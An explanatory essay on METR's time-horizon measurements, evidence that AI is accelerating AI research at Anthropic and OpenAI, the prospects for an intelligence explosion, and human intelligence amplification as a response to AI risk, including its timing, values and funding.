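METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours by November 2026.

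Doubling every 3.6 months means growing about tenfold a year. If that continued, the time horizon would reach 2,000 hours, a full working year, in about September 2028. A child conceived in the month METR published its results would then be about a year old. Even if the doubling time grew to three years, the time horizon would double ten times in a 30-year human generation, a thousandfold increase.

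METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour time horizon doesn't mean a model can do everything a person can do in two hours. The tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, and the human times come from people new to the project, who are slower than its regular staff. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time barely changed, but that the horizons could be 2.3 times too high or too low. At METR's rate, an error that large equals only about four months of progress.

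The writer Ramez Naam raises a more serious objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He compared forecasts based on benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80 percent success rate, the forecast time horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant 33-fold gap would amount to a delay of about 18 months, but Naam finds that the gap is growing, so AI may be improving more slowly at real work than at METR's tasks.

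Models are also weaker at judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So smarter scientists could still contribute a great deal now, but no method that might produce them is ready.

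### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR has also examined whether AI is speeding up its own development. Its staff spent eleven weeks studying the AI company Anthropic for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

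Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check that guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

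Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of overall progress would require a much larger increase in researchers' productivity. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Better models come partly from more computing power, so if only algorithms are improving faster, they must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and computers to run their experiments. If the two matter equally, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of research labour, and researchers would have to be four to nine times as productive.

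Cotra then adjusts for low-hanging fruit. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more to maintain the new pace. She thinks that after several months, researchers may need to be about ten times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic staff informally report a factor of about 12. This calculation accounts for Hanson's objection, and progress has still sped up.

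If every 15 IQ points doubled a person's research speed, a tenfold speedup would require about 50 more points. On that rough assumption, AI may already have sped up Anthropic's researchers in a matter of months by as much as Benson-Tilsen's proposed ten standard deviations of embryo selection would raise a child's eventual research speed.

Sceptics accept that progress is faster but doubt that AI is the main reason. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company with more productive researchers would also buy more compute for their experiments. In Tadepalli's model, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so doubling progress requires researchers to be 3.5 times as productive if compute stays fixed, but only twice as productive if compute also doubles. After accounting for the extra compute, Tadepalli attributes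 less than half of the acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that growth in *training* compute did not explain the speedup, but that conclusion does not cover the compute used for experiments.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running series of comments, nostalgebraist offers another explanation. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began training models to reason at length through reinforcement learning, which rewards them for successful answers. Anthropic had a similar speedup in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit later. If so, its pace should now stay roughly constant. A second clear speedup would be better evidence that AI is driving the progress.

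### Has AI research run out of easy gains?

Another sign of faster progress comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, which measures how badly they predict unseen text, in this case the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast.

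That doesn't mean the models are becoming more capable seven times as fast. Kaplan notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Two broader indices of ability show no similar break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes the gap to differences in how well models use additional output to work on a problem.

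The improvement in loss may also come from OpenAI catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research. If OpenAI fixed its problems, applied those two years of ideas and then used much more computing power, the loss would drop suddenly without any help from AIs doing research.

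These findings count against the idea that AI research has already run out of easy gains. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no diminishing returns strong enough to prevent further acceleration, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of several possible bottlenecks. But companies have also been adding staff and computers, which can hide the fact that progress is getting harder, as with computer chips.

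To separate the two, economists estimate *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. If researchers don't duplicate each other's work, the difficulty exponent *b* is 1/*r*. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025) guessed that *r* for AI software was about 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. That puts *b* at about 0.8, just below the explosion threshold of 1, but with a range of 0.3 to 2.5. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho (2024) estimated an *r* of about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. That puts *b* at about 1.2, which would rule out an explosion.

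A fixed supply of computers would make an explosion harder. In Tadepalli's model, doubling labour alone has only 55 percent of the effect, on a logarithmic scale, of doubling both labour and computers. An explosion would then require *r* above 1.8 and *b* below 0.55. The central estimate doesn't meet this condition, though better software might also reduce the computing power that experiments need, which would relax it.

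In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) writes that he now thinks more capable AI adds much more research labour than he had expected, but he has changed his mind only slightly about whether that labour can overcome a shortage of computers. He now finds an intelligence explosion more likely but writes that "it could still go either way," which seems about right.

Progress may also be faster where success is easy to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* argues that AI systems can do research without people and still meet diminishing returns. AI would then do the research that is easy for it, and people would remain valuable for the rest.

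We can't infer much about the exponent for brains from the exponent for AI, because brains are much harder to experiment on than software. Human enhancement would also still have to wait for trials to finish and children to grow up. Hanson's objection has so far been a poor reason to expect AI progress to slow down, but it may still be a good reason to expect progress on drugs or implants to slow.

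### Smarter people as a response to AI risk

Some people want to amplify human intelligence because they fear an intelligence explosion in machines. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and they call for an international halt. They see making people smarter as a promising use of the time gained, because those people could work on alignment, the problem of making an AI reliably pursue what its makers intend. One large improvement would be enough if it produced people able to solve alignment, so the plan does not require an intelligence explosion in humans.

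Benson-Tilsen makes a fuller case in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), where HIA stands for human intelligence amplification. One of his arguments is a "reversal test". Hardly anyone thinks that making people less intelligent would reduce the danger from AI, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were exactly the safest. So more intelligence would probably help. He accepts that this isn't a proof. The test also doesn't account for timing, and an increase that would be good over a century could be harmful if AI companies benefited from it first.

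His better argument is that building safe AI takes more understanding than building dangerous AI. Developers can learn from failed attempts to make AI more powerful, but they may not get a second chance if they fail to control a superhuman AI. Safety therefore depends more on getting things right in advance, so extra brainpower should help safety more than it helps the race to build AI.

Even if this is true, smarter people could still speed up AI. Many of the most able mathematicians and programmers already work on it, and enhanced ones might too. Benson-Tilsen replies that smarter AI researchers would be more likely to recognise the danger, and that others would find it hard to continue if nearly everyone smarter than them objected. But today's leading researchers are already very able and still disagree about the risk, and Benson-Tilsen acknowledges that very intelligent people can talk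 themselves into false beliefs.

The plan's greatest weakness is timing. If doctors could safely add 50 IQ points to an embryo today, the first researchers to benefit would start work in about 2050. Benson-Tilsen doubts confident predictions that powerful AI will arrive soon, but he also wants a pause in its development. The pauses that AI companies are discussing would probably be much shorter than a genetic programme needs. Kaplan describes a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for companies to stop at agreed levels of capability until they could understand and monitor their models well enough to continue. A genetic programme would need a halt of at least two decades, which governments would have to enforce while computers kept getting cheaper.

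Enhanced people might also have different values. A child selected from a couple's own embryos would grow up in an ordinary family and probably care about much the same things as other people. The risk is larger for someone whose adult brain has thousands of new connections, and larger still for an upload that engineers have modified many times. Benson-Tilsen is sceptical of brain emulation mainly because he thinks it is dangerous.

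Unequal access could give a small group a great deal of power. Suppose 1 percent of people, chosen at random, gained 45 IQ points. The number of people with IQs above 160 would rise about fiftyfold, which is why advocates prefer a few large gains to many small ones. But about 98 percent of those people would be enhanced. If only rich families could afford the treatment, their children would dominate fields that depend on exceptional ability. Benson-Tilsen says amplification would spread power only if it were widely available.

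### Who is paying for it

Very little money goes directly into making healthy people much smarter. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on risks to humanity's future, planned to give $2 million to $4 million in 2026 through a grant round on "human self-enhancement and empowerment". Benson-Tilsen, one of the people recommending grants, also helped start the Berkeley Genomics Project, a small organisation that promotes genetic methods and held a conference on reproductive technology in 2025.

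Companies with medical aims have raised much more. Neuralink raised about $650 million in 2025, and Merge Labs about $250 million in early 2026. Preventive, an American start-up that studies embryo editing, raised about $30 million in 2025 and says it wants to prevent inherited disease. Their work could later help with enhancement, which would also benefit from better electrodes or safer editing. But the Associated Press reported that Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 raised about $81 billion, roughly 20,000 times the upper limit of the fund's grant round. Investors expect AI to pay off sooner, so the funding gap is unlikely to close without government money.

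### Could AI speed up the biology?

AI could speed up the development of the biological methods. In 2025 Google DeepMind released AlphaGenome, a model that predicts how changing a single letter of DNA affects the activity of genes. Such models could help geneticists find which variant in a stretch of DNA causes a difference and which ones merely accompany it. In the earlier example, a hundred edits would add 48 IQ points if all were at causal sites, but only 16 if a third were. If AI raised the share to two-thirds, the gain would double to 32 points. AI could also design more accurate editing guides, predict which drugs will fail and trace neurons in brain scans.

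Using AI to speed up research would help most with methods that work on adults. Suppose an adult treatment needs ten years of research and five years of trials. If AI made the research ten times as fast, the total would fall from 15 years to six. If iterated embryo selection also needed ten years of research, followed by 25 years for the first children to be born, grow up and train, the same speedup would cut the total only from 35 years to 26. AI tutors might shorten the training, but not the childhood before it. Biologists would need far more accurate simulations of the human body than they have now to replace the years of watching for harms that appear slowly.

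If AI did most of this research, the people it enhanced might play little part in the next round. Suppose a brain-research team gets ten units of work from AI and one from its human members. If the two are interchangeable, making the humans twice as fast raises the total from 11 units to 12, a gain of 9 percent. People would be getting smarter because machines were improving, and the machines would keep improving without them. But if every result had to wait for human judgement, making the humans twice as fast could double the team's output, and their intelligence would still matter to the feedback loop.

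A human-led explosion is more plausible if governments halt the development of more powerful AI but let scientists keep using existing systems for biology. The AI would then stay the same from one round to the next, so any acceleration would have to come mainly from the people. They would still need a treatment that works on adults, or each round would have to wait for children to grow up.
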